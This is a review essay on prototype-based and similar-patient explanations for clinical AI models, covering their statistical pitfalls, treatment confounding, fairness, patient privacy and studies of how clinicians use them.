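If a doctor agrees that her patient closely resembles an exemplar who died in hospital, she can still infer very little about her patient's risk from that death. By the usual 95% confidence interval, one death in one patient is consistent with any death rate from 2.5% to 100%. She also needs to know how many patients the exemplar represents and how many of them died. If 2 of 10 similar patients died, the underlying death rate could plausibly be between 6% and 51%. If 20 of 100 died, the range narrows to between 13% and 29%.

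A single case can still be persuasive. In interviews reported in *Primary care clinicians’ views of paediatric respiratory infection surveillance information*, some clinicians seemed to judge sick children against others they had seen, without allowing for how common each illness was. One GP described looking out for croup after seeing one case. *Strengthening HIV and HIV co‐morbidity care in low‐ and middle‐income countries* warns that people recall rare, dramatic outcomes more easily, which can distort health workers' sense of risk.

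### Six kidney patients and their groups

PPN's kidney disease example shows how far an exemplar's outcome can differ from her group's. Yu and colleagues list six exemplars, chosen from 662 patients, in one table and describe each exemplar's group in another. A group contains all the patients more similar to its exemplar than to the other five. Both tables number their rows from 0 to 5, but the numbers don't correspond. For example, exemplar 4 is a 79-year-old man, while group 4 is 93% female. Yu and colleagues don't give the pairing below, which is inferred from age and sex.

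| Exemplar | Outcome | Average age of group | Men in group | Death rate of group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, 42 | Died | 39 | 11.6% | 9.5% |
| Man, 45 | Died | 44 | 94.7% | 18.2% |
| Woman, 62 | Survived | 58 | 14.4% | 35.1% |
| Man, 59 | Died | 64 | 96.2% | 42.3% |
| Woman, 81 | Survived | 73 | 7.0% | 56.3% |
| Man, 79 | Survived | 75 | 78.3% | 76.1% |

In five of the six pairs, the exemplar had the less common outcome in its group. A doctor who relied on the exemplars alone would get the risk backwards for the two safest groups and the two most dangerous ones.

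PPN ignores outcomes when it picks exemplars, so an exemplar's test results may be typical even if her outcome is not. But if each exemplar's outcome were a random draw from the group, five or more mismatches would occur only about 0.6% of the time, so one of the tables may contain a mistake. Yu and colleagues label the exemplars' outcomes "positive" and "negative", and if "positive" meant survival here instead of death, only one pair would be mismatched. A doctor who saw only the exemplars could not notice such an error.

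Yu and colleagues do not report how many patients are in each group, so the precision of the death rates is unclear. A hospital should calculate these rates from patients the model did not train on, because training pulls patients with the same outcome together and can make the groups look more different than they are. Even an accurate rate may not apply to everyone in a group. The youngest group is 11.6% male, so its 9.5% death rate mostly describes women, and the rate among its men could be quite different.

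### Outcomes depend on treatment

A group's death rate also reflects the care its members received. *The risks of risk assessment* (Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that predicted death from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a low risk. These patients had often received intensive hospital care, which kept them alive. The developers intended low-risk patients to be treated at home, where asthma patients would not have had that care. A prototype model trained on the same records might show a doctor an asthma patient who recovered, but the similarity score would not show whether intensive care was the reason.

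Suppose 100 patients resemble a prototype patient who survived. Ninety of them had intensive care, and 9 of those died. Of the 10 who did not have it, 4 died. The group's death rate is 13%, but a new patient who will not get intensive care is more like the 10 who went without it, of whom 40% died. Even 40% may be wrong for the new patient, because doctors may have kept those 10 out of intensive care for a reason such as frailty.

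Treatment can also look harmful, because the patients who most need it are the most likely both to get it and to do badly (*Leveraging text data for causal inference using electronic health records*, 2023). Van Geloven and colleagues give an example from PREDICT, a model of cardiovascular risk developed on over 400,000 people in New Zealand. For one woman who smokes and takes blood pressure drugs, it predicts an 11% risk over five years. Changing the input to say that she doesn't take the drugs lowers the predicted risk to 8%. This is probably because past high blood pressure, which the model does not include, led people to take the drugs and also raised their risk, so the result is not a reason for her to stop taking them.

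A display should at least show how the prototype patient was treated. Clinicians at a cancer institute who helped define patient similarity for *Computing patient similarity based on unstructured clinical notes* (2026) chose ten categories, including medication, overall treatment strategy and specific type of treatment, such as surgery.

*DITTO* (2024), a system for head and neck cancer, compares treated with untreated patients. It finds patients with similar embeddings and keeps those who had a similar predicted chance of receiving the treatment. It then compares how often each outcome occurred with and without treatment. If either group has fewer than five patients, it loosens the matching. Five patients are too few to estimate a rate reliably, and matching cannot correct for unrecorded reasons for treatment.

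### Recommending changes from prototypes

Rana and colleagues use ProtoPal, the Japanese check-up system, to recommend lifestyle changes and estimate how much these would reduce a person's risk. They believe it is the first system to do this with prototypes. It starts from the healthy prototype nearest to the person:

1. The program copies some or all of the prototype's habits, such as smoking, diet and exercise, into the person's record.
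2. An autoencoder trained on people near that prototype generates the test results to go with the new habits.
3. The program recalculates the risk for this simulated person, called a "digital twin".

In the published example, an invented person's risk score for type 2 diabetes falls from 91.4% to 47.0% after a complete change of habits. Doctors, psychologists and patients told the developers that people resist changing everything at once. ProtoPal therefore also has a planner that suggests one change at a time, always the one that lowers the score most.

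These percentages are the share of nearby prototypes that are diseased, weighted by closeness, not probabilities of getting diabetes. With one nearby prototype of each kind, a score of 91.4% would mean that the healthy prototype was 10.6 times as far away as the diseased one, and 47.0% would mean that the healthy one was slightly nearer. Copying a healthy prototype's habits tends to bring the simulated person closer to it, so the score would probably fall even if those habits had no effect on diabetes. The improvement in HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, is also simulated, although Rana and colleagues write that the lower risk is "confirmed" by it.

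Rana and colleagues used only each person's first check-up, so the program's data also didn't show what happens when someone changes their habits. The data showed only how people with different habits differ, and those differences may have other causes. Van Geloven and colleagues describe how mistaking such differences for effects nearly influenced policy during the COVID-19 pandemic. A model based on the records of over 17 million British adults estimated a lower risk of death from COVID-19 for smokers than for non-smokers, probably because it adjusted for lung disease and other conditions that smoking can cause. Its developers warned against reading the result as an effect of smoking, but France almost excluded smokers from its shielding policies. ProtoPal avoids part of this problem by updating the test results along with the habits, but it still treats differences between people as effects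 of their habits.

The only numerical evidence for ProtoPal is its comparison with the Cox model, which tested how well ProtoPal ranks people's risk, not whether following its advice would reduce that risk. Many of the people in the dataset came back for later check-ups, so Rana and colleagues could compare the simulated changes with what happened to those who did change their habits. A randomised trial would be more convincing, since people who choose to exercise more may differ from others in many ways.

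### Patients the prototypes fit badly

Some patients resemble none of the prototypes. *Overlooked and Underutilized* (Karolczak and Stefanowski, 2026) suggests treating a large distance from every prototype as a warning that the prediction may be unreliable. ProSeNet's similarities could provide this warning, because they are all close to zero for an unusual patient. ProtoEHR's attention weights add up to 1 for every patient, so they can't show that a patient is far from all the prototypes. PPN likewise assigns every patient to an exemplar's group, however poor the match. Its six kidney exemplars cover only three primary diseases, so a patient with any other primary disease is matched to an exemplar with a different disease.

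ProtoPatient uses one prototype per diagnosis, so a heart attack patient who is only short of breath may be far from a prototype that mostly reflects chest pain. Van Aken and colleagues report that ProtoPatient improved accuracy most for rare diagnoses, but that two doctors who reviewed its exemplars found some of those for very rare conditions unhelpful.

Clustering can also merge a small group into a larger one. *Hearing Lips in Noise* (2023), a paper on speech recognition, explains that K-means, the method PPN uses, tends to produce clusters of similar size, so the centre of a small cluster drifts towards the majority. For example, suppose each embedding is a single number. Forty-five patients are at 0, another 45 are at 4, and ten patients from a minority group are at 7. If there are two centres and the minority has its own, the other 90 patients share a centre at 2, and the total squared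 distance from patients to their centres is 360. Grouping the minority with the patients at 4 reduces the total to about 74, which is better by the K-means criterion. The shared centre is then at about 4.5, so the exemplar, which is the real patient nearest the centre, comes from the majority.

*Socially Fair k-Means Clustering* (2020) proposes placing the centres to reduce the average squared distance for whichever group is worse off. Developers would have to decide in advance which groups to protect.

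No published study seems to have compared how well prototype models for health records serve different groups of patients. The most direct evidence comes from photographs of faces. *Pantypes* (Kjærsgaard, Boubekki and Clemmensen, 2024) compares two ways of keeping prototypes apart. The first pushes them to be at right angles, but prototypes at right angles may still cover little of the latent space. For example, prototypes at (3, 0) and (0, 3) span nine times the area of prototypes at (1, 0) and (0, 1), though both pairs are at right angles. The second method rewards a larger area, or a larger volume when there are more than two prototypes.

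With the first method, accuracy was 96.4% for White men, who made up 23% of the dataset, and 91.7% for Black women, who made up 9%. The second method nearly closed the gap, raising accuracy for Black women to 94.9% and lowering it slightly for White men, to 95.2%. Kjærsgaard and colleagues caution that this method spreads prototypes over whatever varies most, which in uncropped photographs might be the background. In health records, it might be the number of tests each patient had.

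Showing a language model earlier cases may also narrow some gaps between patient groups in the share of deaths it misses. *Improving Fairness of Large Language Model-Based ICU Mortality Prediction via Case-Based Prompting* (2025) reports that the gap between men and women fell from 8.3 percentage points to 0.3, but partly because the model missed more deaths among women (25.6%, up from 22.3%). The gap between White patients and others fell from 8.4 points to 2.2, almost entirely because the model missed fewer deaths among the others. A 12.6-point gap between age groups remained.

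Researchers should compare a model's performance across diagnosis groups as well as demographic groups. *Monitoring fairness in machine learning models that predict patient mortality* (2024) found that the AUROC of an ordinary intensive care model varied only from about 0.92 to 0.93 by race, but from 0.82 to 0.96 by diagnosis group.

### The exemplar's privacy

An exemplar is a real patient whose record may be shown to many strangers. Yu and colleagues published their six patients' ages to a hundredth of a year, along with their sex, diabetes status and kidney disease. Anyone who knows when the hospital recorded an age that precise can narrow the patient's birthday to about four days. Yu and colleagues removed private information from the dataset beforehand, and may have altered the ages in doing so.

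Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, measured how much example-based explanations can reveal. They trained a simple model on 2,000 hospital records and explained each prediction by the training records that had influenced it most. They then entered every training record to see whether its own explanation included it. If it does, someone who already has a person's data can confirm that the person was in the dataset. With five examples per explanation, 63% of the records appeared in their own explanations. These included the records of every child under ten, a group that made up only 0.2% of the data, or about four records.

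Prototype models expose far fewer patients, because they show the same exemplars to everyone. PPN would show 6 of the 662 kidney patients. But every user would see those six, and a patient used as the exemplar for a rare disease may be easy to identify.

Showing only part of a record reveals less about the patient. MEDIC's prototypes contain a few findings, given as ranges, so they would be much harder to trace to a person than a full chart. But the doctor could not see how the prototype patient was treated or look for other differences from her own patient.

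Another approach is differential privacy, which adds randomness so that no single patient's record can affect the output much. At a common setting, including or leaving out one patient changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most 2.7. *Differentially Private Prototypes for Imbalanced Transfer Learning* (2024) describes two ways to apply it to prototypes. One adds noise to the prototypes, and the other uses the private data to choose prototypes from a public dataset. Both are designed for datasets with some very small classes, and both performed well on four image datasets.

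Small groups need more noise to protect each patient's privacy. If a value lies between 0 and 1, one patient can change the average of 1,000 patients by at most 0.001, but the average of ten by up to 0.1, so hiding that patient's contribution takes a hundred times as much noise. Patients in small groups, who already lack a good exemplar, would therefore tend to get the least accurate ones. An exemplar chosen from public records doesn't have to be distorted, but may come from a hospital with different patients and treatments.

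A third option is to generate an artificial patient. Karolczak and Stefanowski recommend combining this with differential privacy, and *Towards Case-based Interpretability for Medical Federated Learning* (2024) presents an early version for hospitals that train a model together without sharing their data. *Towards Privacy-preserving Explanations in Medical Image Analysis* (2021) argues that a protected example must remain understandable and serve as evidence for the decision. An artificial patient can illustrate what a group has in common but had no real treatment or outcome, so the display would still need the death rate of the real patients it represents.

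## Do clinicians understand these explanations and find them useful?

Two doctors who reviewed ProtoPatient's exemplars found most of them helpful. ProtoEHR, PPN and MEDIC report no evaluation by clinicians, so most of the other evidence comes from systems that show past patients but aren't prototype models. Clinicians often find such examples easy enough to follow, but many would rather see which facts about their own patient raised the risk. These studies mainly record opinions, and an explanation that clinicians like may not improve their decisions.

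### ProtoPatient's exemplars

Van Aken and colleagues asked one specialist and one resident to use a demo of ProtoPatient on 20 randomly chosen patient letters. The doctors first identified the patients' 23 principal diagnoses and then rated the exemplar shown for each.

| Question about the exemplar | Yes or mostly | Partly | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it show typical signs of the diagnosis? | 21 | – | 2 |
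| Are the highlighted parts of its note relevant? | 21 | 2 | 0 |
| Does it help with the diagnosis? | 17 | – | 6 |

At least four exemplars showed typical signs but didn't help. The unhelpful exemplars included some for very rare conditions and some that differed greatly from the new patient.

These ratings are encouraging, but the doctors gave them after identifying the diagnoses. The ratings show that most exemplars suited those diagnoses, but not whether the exemplars would have helped the doctors reach them. The doctors also didn't rate randomly chosen patients with the same diagnoses, who might have seemed just as helpful. Two doctors are too few to represent the profession, and with only 23 ratings, the true share of helpful exemplars could plausibly be from 54% to 87%.

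The doctors also judged the words that ProtoPatient highlighted in the new patients' letters, this time for all 203 diagnoses that the program had predicted or missed.

| ProtoPatient's prediction | Diagnoses | Highlights mostly relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 88 | 78 (89%) |
| Predicted, but not in the patient's codes | 71 | 50 (70%) |
| Missed | 44 | 22 (50%) |

Highlights looked sensible for most of the predictions that counted as wrong, so a doctor couldn't use them to tell good predictions from bad ones. Van Aken and colleagues note that hospitals often leave very common conditions uncoded, so some of those predictions may have been right. They don't report exemplar ratings separately for right and wrong predictions, so it is unclear whether the exemplars for wrong predictions were equally convincing.

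### Influential patients and the risk of relapse

Anjara, Janik and colleagues (2023), in *Examining explainable clinical decision support systems with think aloud protocols*, tested a system that predicts whether early-stage lung cancer will return. One program predicts the risk, and a second then looks for past patients who influenced the prediction. The second program has a step called "aggregating for prototype", but the system is not a prototype model, because this step runs after the prediction and can't affect it.

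Ten oncologists from one hospital in Madrid took part by video call. They first watched a one-minute video about the system's goals, which did not explain how it worked. They then thought aloud while looking at mock-up screens for two patients, one straightforward and one complex. For the straightforward patient, they first saw only a 61% risk of relapse. The researchers then added the explanation, which showed the characteristics of the patient and of a few influential past patients.

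Seven of the ten participants said the examples confused them, and only three understood the approach. Four considered the system useful. Six couldn't see it fitting into their working day, although four of those six would use it if the developers changed it. Three would recommend it to a colleague.

The oncologists' comments suggest several reasons for the confusion:

- **The size of the sample.** Some thought that the risk came only from the two or three patients on the screen, although the screen mentioned a sample of over 1,000. One doubted that anyone could predict relapse from so few people.
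- **Poor matches.** One oncologist rejected the comparison for the complex patient because the influential patient had received a different type of treatment and surgery.
- **Too much detail, in no useful order.** The screen did not rank the characteristics by importance, and some were vague. "Cardiopathy" could mean a serious heart problem or a well-controlled irregular heartbeat, and "smoker" didn't say how much the person smoked.
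- **Familiar information.** One oncologist pointed out that the table repeated facts about the patient that doctors had entered themselves.

Most of the oncologists found the risk alone insufficient, and one said that the screen became clearer once it showed what the example patients had in common and how they differed. Others wanted to know which characteristics mattered most, or to see results from the whole group of patients. Several asked for a calculator that would show how the risk changed with different treatments, like a breast cancer tool they had used before. A model trained only on past records can't safely provide this, as PREDICT's misleading result for blood pressure drugs showed.

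The study has clear limits. All ten oncologists worked in the same department and met regularly, so they may have discussed the system. Most spoke in English, which was not their main language. They also saw only two cases, on static screens, so the results cover only their first impressions.

A true prototype model might not remove their doubts about small samples, since ProSeNet, for example, really does compare each patient with only a few prototypes. An oncologist could fully understand this comparison and still not trust it. Showing the outcomes of each prototype's whole group would address the objection more directly than describing the exemplar better.

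### Similar patients compared with other explanations

Hou and Wang (2025), in *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction*, surveyed 32 American clinicians, including 25 nurses and three doctors. The model in the survey used admission notes from MIMIC-III to predict whether a patient would die in hospital. Each participant saw one example of each of these four explanations:

- words highlighted by LIME
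- words highlighted according to the model's attention weights
- the three most similar past patients, with medical terms that matched the new patient's note in orange and other terms in blue
- reasons for and against the prediction, written by GPT-4

A separate search found the similar patients after the prediction, so this was not a prototype model either. The search considered only past patients who had the outcome the model predicted. If the model predicted death, the clinician saw three patients who had died, even if most of the new patient's closest matches had survived. ProSeNet, by contrast, can also show similar patients who survived.

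Fifteen participants preferred GPT-4's reasons, 12 preferred LIME, and none ranked the attention highlights first. Similar patients were the least popular choice for real clinical use. Hou and Wang report an average rank of 4 out of 4 for similar patients, which would mean that every participant ranked them last. This is hard to reconcile with the other results, because the remaining five participants may have ranked similar patients first.

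Participants disagreed about how easy similar patients were to understand as explanations, with rankings spread almost evenly from first to last. More participants said that similar patients increased their trust than said so of LIME or the attention highlights. Seven described possible clinical uses, such as planning treatment or supporting a diagnosis. However, 14 wanted better explanations, for example with fewer highlighted drugs that were irrelevant to the outcome, or with past patients whose main complaint was closer to the new patient's.

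Hou and Wang conclude that clinicians strongly prefer methods that resemble clinical reasoning, including similar patients. Their rankings support this for GPT-4's reasons but not for similar patients. Clinicians' preference for GPT-4's reasons is also not evidence that those reasons are faithful to the model. GPT-4 received the note and the predicted outcome but had no access to the model's calculation, so it could only suggest plausible reasons for the prediction.

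Examples did better in research on prescribing by a group led by Mohammad Naiseh. In *Explainable recommendation* (2021), 16 doctors and pharmacists used a mock-up AI tool and decided whether to accept each of ten recommendations, some of them wrong. The tool used five kinds of explanation:

| Explanation | What the user sees |
|---|---|
| Local | The factors behind this recommendation |
| Global | The model's general rules |
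| Counterfactual | A change that would alter the recommendation |
| Example-based | Similar cases from the data |
| Confidence | How certain the model is |

Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024) summarise a study by Naiseh's group in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI*, a review of ten studies. Participants sometimes skipped the explanations because they seemed repetitive, complicated or irrelevant, or because reading them delayed the decision. Others misunderstood them or used them only to confirm what they already thought. Naiseh's group looked for problems that occurred with all five kinds of explanation, so the study can't show whether examples caused more or fewer problems than the other kinds.

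In the follow-up study, *How the different explanation classes impact trust calibration*, Naiseh, Al-Thani and colleagues (2023) compared all the kinds of explanation except confidence by testing them with 41 medical practitioners who often used decision-support systems. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, the practitioners found examples and counterfactuals easier to understand than local and global explanations, but the explanations did not help them identify wrong recommendations. Several practitioners were reluctant to use the tool because some of its decisions took so much effort to understand.

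### Why the reactions differed

The doctors in the ProtoPatient study and the Madrid oncologists reacted very differently when shown past patients. Hou and Wang's survey helps explain why, because it shares some features with each study.

| | ProtoPatient | Relapse study | Hou and Wang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Diagnosis | Return of lung cancer | Death in hospital |
| Past patients shown | One typical patient per diagnosis | A few influential patients | Three similar patients with the predicted outcome |
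| Display | Highlighted phrases from notes | Table of characteristics | Notes with matching terms coloured |
| Participants | 2 doctors | 10 oncologists | 32 clinicians, mostly nurses |
| Reaction | 17 of 23 exemplars helpful | 7 of 10 people confused | Mixed on understanding, least preferred for use |

The first two results in the bottom row measure different things, since one is a count of exemplars and the other is a count of people. Still, the difference between them probably isn't due entirely to which two doctors were chosen for ProtoPatient. For two of the ten oncologists picked at random, the probability that neither was confused is only 1 in 15 (3/10 × 2/9).

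The type of prediction is probably the most important difference. A doctor shown an exemplar of pneumonia can immediately check whether her patient has the same signs. A predicted relapse hasn't happened yet, so she can't check for it, and she can infer little from the outcomes of one or two earlier patients.

The displays and the doctors' familiarity with the systems probably mattered too. ProtoPatient picks out a few phrases from each note, while the relapse system listed many characteristics without ranking them. The doctors using ProtoPatient also had time to get used to it as they worked through 20 letters, whereas the oncologists were seeing their system for the first time. Only ProtoPatient's examples are tied to its calculation, but this probably made little difference because a doctor could not tell from the screen.

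Hou and Wang's survey fits this account. Their system highlighted parts of notes, as ProtoPatient does, and many participants found the similar patients understandable. But participants showed little interest in using similar patients in practice, and the system, like the relapse one, predicted a future event. This is only suggestive, since most participants were nurses and they were choosing between four explanations. A better test would show the same doctors the same exemplars, once to support a diagnosis and once to support a risk prediction. Until then, the Madrid oncologists are probably a better guide than ProtoPatient's doctors to how clinicians would react to prototypes for death or readmission.

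### What clinicians ask for

In three studies from 2026, researchers asked clinicians what they want from explanations of risk predictions. None of the studies showed clinicians past patients, so we can't tell from them whether clinicians would like prototypes, but the answers show what a prototype display would have to offer.

In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units about a tool that warns when a patient may deteriorate. Ten of the 14 wanted information they could act on, such as how the patient's breathing rate or blood pressure had changed over time. Nine wanted the patient's history and other illnesses taken into account. Seven asked for short, optional explanations, and six wanted to know how certain the prediction was or whether it might be biased.

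The clinicians also saw two explanation methods give different reasons for the same alert, or rank the same reasons differently. This did not worry them much as long as the alert was correct. They planned to examine the patient anyway, and six of them trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. Clinicians may therefore not notice, or not mind, if a prototype has little to do with the prediction. But all the alerts in the interviews were correct, so the study doesn't show how clinicians would react to a convincing explanation of a false alarm.

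*Prescribing a dose of transparency* (Haas, Högemann and Thomas, 2026) reports interviews with 12 cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist in Germany. The participants compared three explanations of one patient's risk of worsening heart failure. Twelve of the 15 ranked SHAP first, mainly because its bar chart showed at a glance which blood results mattered. The counterfactuals were altered versions of the same patient's results, not results from other people, although the paper calls them "example-based".

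The third explanation was a rule based on two blood results, similar in form to one of MEDIC's short prototypes. Participants could read it very quickly, but ten thought it too simple or said it gave them nothing new. MEDIC's prototypes usually contain more than two findings, but clinicians could raise the same objection if any specialist would already have checked those findings.

Six participants also misread the three rows of counterfactuals as one patient's results over time. A doctor could similarly mistake three prototype patients shown side by side for three stages of an illness. Clear labels would probably prevent this, and most of the participants' confusion about SHAP's units disappeared after a short explanation.

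*How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 39 nurses and physicians at two American academic medical centres. The survey compared three kinds of explanation for five made-up patients at high risk of death or transfer to intensive care. Participants rated how strongly they agreed that each explanation increased their trust in the prediction, from −2 (strong disagreement) to +2 (strong agreement).

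| Explanation | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Attribution (how much each measurement contributed) | 0.54 |
| Counterfactual (what would have to change) | 0.37 |
| Rule (conditions sufficient for the prediction) | 0.30 |

Attribution also came first for helping participants understand the model, though the differences are small. Thirty of the 39 participants preferred a list of only the most important measurements to a complete one, and 18 wanted to see more than one kind of explanation together. Eight of Haas and colleagues' participants also wanted to combine explanations, and one suggested showing SHAP by default and letting users click for more detail.

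Prototypes could fit into a layered display of this kind. For the invented 67-year-old woman, the screen might first list the facts that raised her risk most, such as septicaemia and mechanical ventilation. Below that, it might show that 105 of the 140 patients closest to her main prototype died, and link to the exemplar's chart. This would give a busy doctor the short answer first and address the oncologists' objection about small samples.

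ProSeNet doesn't directly provide the list of facts these clinicians ask for. Its sum shows how much each prototype added to the risk, but not how much each code in the woman's record did. The developers would have to estimate that with a post hoc method such as SHAP, the kind of explanation that Rudin wanted prototypes to replace. PPN's exact split between tests comes closer to what the clinicians want, though a doctor still couldn't check it by hand.

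## Do clinicians decide better when they see prototypes or similar cases?

Clinicians usually do better with a model's prediction than without it, but there is little evidence that prototypes or similar cases add much. When ten clinicians estimated the age of fetuses from ultrasound images, seeing the model's prediction cut their average error by a third. The further change when they also saw prototypes was small enough to be due to chance. Lay people judging skin lesions were no better at rejecting wrong predictions when they also saw similar images.

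### What a trial has to compare

Doctors can like an explanation that doesn't help their patients. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* reports that dermatologists trusted a system more, and were more confident in their diagnoses, when it added text and highlighted regions to its predictions. Greater trust and confidence are useful when the prediction is right but can do harm when it is wrong.

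The aim of an explanation is appropriate reliance, which means following the model when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. A doctor who always follows a model that is right 85% of the time will also be right 85% of the time. An explanation should help her do better by catching some of the model's errors.

To test whether prototypes or similar cases improve decisions, a trial needs to compare clinicians' decisions with no help, with the prediction alone, and with the prediction and its explanation. The prediction-only condition separates the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction. The trial also needs enough wrong predictions to report results for them separately, because an overall average mostly reflects the cases the model got right.

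*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports that dermatologists' balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 2.8 percentage points higher with AI that gave explanations than with AI that did not. Neither of these melanoma studies is evidence about prototypes.

### Ten clinicians and the age of a fetus

Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, ran all three conditions with a prototype model. They adapted ProtoPNet, the bird-recognising network, to estimate a fetus's age from an ultrasound image of its head. The model classifies each image into one of 13 age ranges, most about two weeks wide. It has 65 prototypes, too many to show, so the researchers removed the weaker links between prototypes and age ranges. Four prototypes then accounted for 80% of the model's reasoning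 on average, up from 42%.

Nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar each judged 65 images in three stages, at least a day apart. They worked alone in the first stage, saw the model's prediction in the second, and also saw prototypes and heat maps in the third.

| | Average error (days) | Estimates within the model's range |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians alone | 23.5 | 35% |
| With the prediction | 15.7 | 70% |
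| With the prediction and explanation | 14.3 | 73% |
| Model alone | 9.4 | – |

Nicolson and colleagues found that showing clinicians a model's predictions with explanations cut the error by 9.2 days. Without the second stage, which tested the predictions alone, they could not have known that the predictions accounted for 7.8 of those days, or 85%.

The last 1.4-day improvement could easily be chance (p = 0.6), but the researchers' test treated the two stages as if different people had taken part in each. Using the published changes for each person instead gives a 95% confidence interval from a 4.5-day improvement to a 1.7-day worsening. The study is therefore too small to rule out a useful benefit.

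The result is also uncertain because everyone saw the explanations in the last stage. Practice could have produced the small improvement, or boredom could have hidden a larger one.

The average also hides large differences between people. Six participants improved when they saw the explanations, and four got worse.

| Participant | Change in average error (days) | Comment on the explanations |
|---|---|---|
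| 0 | −7.1 | Showed where the model was looking and improved trust |
| 1 | −7.1 | Suggested where to look, but sometimes completely off |
| 2 | −5.9 | Would feel more confident scanning in real time |
| 3 | −2.8 | Had little influence; some examples were of very different ages |
| 4 | −1.1 | Helped |
| 5 | −0.2 | Very confusing; marked areas often seemed unrelated to the image |
| 6 | +0.4 | Not very useful; proof of accuracy would be enough |
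| 7 | +1.2 | Unclear, so relied on own skill |
| 8 | +4.4 | Lost interest in the model and stopped looking at its predictions |
| 9 | +4.6 | Interesting to see how the model reached its answer |

Some of these changes may have little to do with understanding. Participant 0 agreed with the model on 49% of images before seeing the explanations and on 98% afterwards. The model was much more accurate than the clinicians, so anything that persuaded them to copy it would probably have reduced their error. Participant 8's agreement fell from 97% to 69%, and they did worse. Participants 4 and 6 agreed with the model on every image in both stages, so there was little for the explanations to change.

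People who rated the explanations as more helpful tended to improve more (r = −0.74 between the rating and the change in error). But age, experience and earlier opinions of AI did not predict who would benefit, so a hospital could not have used them to pick those people in advance.

The explanations did not increase trust either. Average agreement with "I trust the algorithm" went from 3.3 to 3.0 on a five-point scale, a change that could be due to chance. Participants became less comfortable with the idea of using machine learning for this task in their own practice. Their average rating fell from 4.3 before the study to 3.5 after it.

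### How the study scored reliance

Nicolson and colleagues also proposed a way to measure appropriate reliance when the answer is a number. Let y be the true age, a the clinician's estimate when working alone, b her estimate after seeing the model's output, and m the model's estimate. Then

she relied on the model if |b − m| < |a − m|

the model was better if |m − y| < |a − y|

A clinician over-relies on a model if she relies on it when it is not better, and under-relies on it if she does not rely on it when it is better. Otherwise, her reliance is appropriate.

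The measure is designed to assess how a sonographer uses the model's advice, not how accurate her final estimate is. Suppose a fetus is 30 weeks old, the sonographer first estimates 26 weeks, and the model estimates 29. If she changes her estimate to 27, the measure counts her reliance as appropriate, although she is still three weeks off. If she changes it to 33, she is also three weeks off, but the measure counts this as under-reliance because she has moved further from the model's estimate.

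Reliance was appropriate for 65.8% of images with the prediction alone and 69.2% with explanations, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.3). With explanations, under-reliance was about twice as common as over-reliance.

These percentages don't show that clinicians could tell good predictions from bad ones. A clinician who always moved her estimate towards the model's would score 75% if the model was better than her on 75% of images. The model was probably better on well over half, since its average error was 9.4 days and the clinicians' was 23.5. It would be more informative to know how often clinicians kept their own estimates when the model's were worse.

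### An EEG study without a prediction-only condition

*Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum* (Barnett, Guo et al., 2022) reports a much larger gain from a prototype model. The model, ProtoPMed-EEG, sorts recordings of brain activity from intensive care into seizures, four seizure-like patterns and "other". Its 45 prototypes are all real recordings. Thirty represent a single class, and 15 fall between two classes.

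Eight of the 13 people invited finished the study. They included a nurse, an EEG technician and several doctors, none of them an EEG expert. Each classified the same 100 recordings twice, two weeks apart, once alone and once with the model. Their average accuracy rose from 47% alone to 71% with the model. Everyone improved, by 11 to 39 percentage points.

Practice explains little of this gain, because the researchers randomly varied which stage came first. The five people who started without the model gained 27 points on average, and the three who started with it gained 20.

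But the assistance combined a prototype recording with a bar chart of the model's probabilities for each class. No one saw the bar chart alone, so we can't tell from this study whether the prototypes helped. If the model was usually right, participants could also have improved by ignoring the prototype and choosing the class with the highest probability. Agreement between participants rose from 47% to 62%, as we would expect if they were copying the same source.

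The participants' comments don't settle whether interpretability helped. One wrote that the probabilities were useful, while another thought the model struggled most with finding comparable recordings. The evidence supports only the value of assistance, although Barnett and colleagues say it shows the value of interpretable assistance. The study also used recordings on which experts largely agreed, so participants probably saw fewer wrong or doubtful predictions than they would on a ward.

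### Similar images in skin diagnosis

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested similar images on far more people and did include a prediction-only condition. The study was published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. The figures for similar images below are from the preprint. Its results for generated text match those quoted from the published version in Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026).

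The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups, all of which saw the model's prediction and its confidence. The first group saw nothing else. The second also saw a heat map, the third saw three similar images from the training data, and the fourth saw a written explanation from GPT-4V, a language model that can read images.

In one experiment, 623 lay people decided whether each of 12 lesions was a melanoma or a harmless mole. The model was right about ten and wrong about two. Without help, participants were right 69.7% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points their accuracy changed with each kind of help.

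| Help | Model right | Model wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

People scored 2.3 points higher with similar images than with the prediction alone when the model was right, and 2.4 points lower when it was wrong. Similar images look helpful overall only because the model was right five times as often as it was wrong. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance, but neither suggests that similar images helped people catch the model's errors.

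The program showed only images with the diagnosis the model had predicted, which probably made errors harder to catch. When the model called a harmless mole a melanoma, the user saw three melanomas. Hou and Wang's system chose past patients in the same way. Also showing the closest harmless moles might have worked better, but Xu and colleagues did not test this.

They suggest that similar images may suit the public better than written explanations because images encourage people to compare for themselves. The images misled people less than the text did, but no less than the prediction alone.

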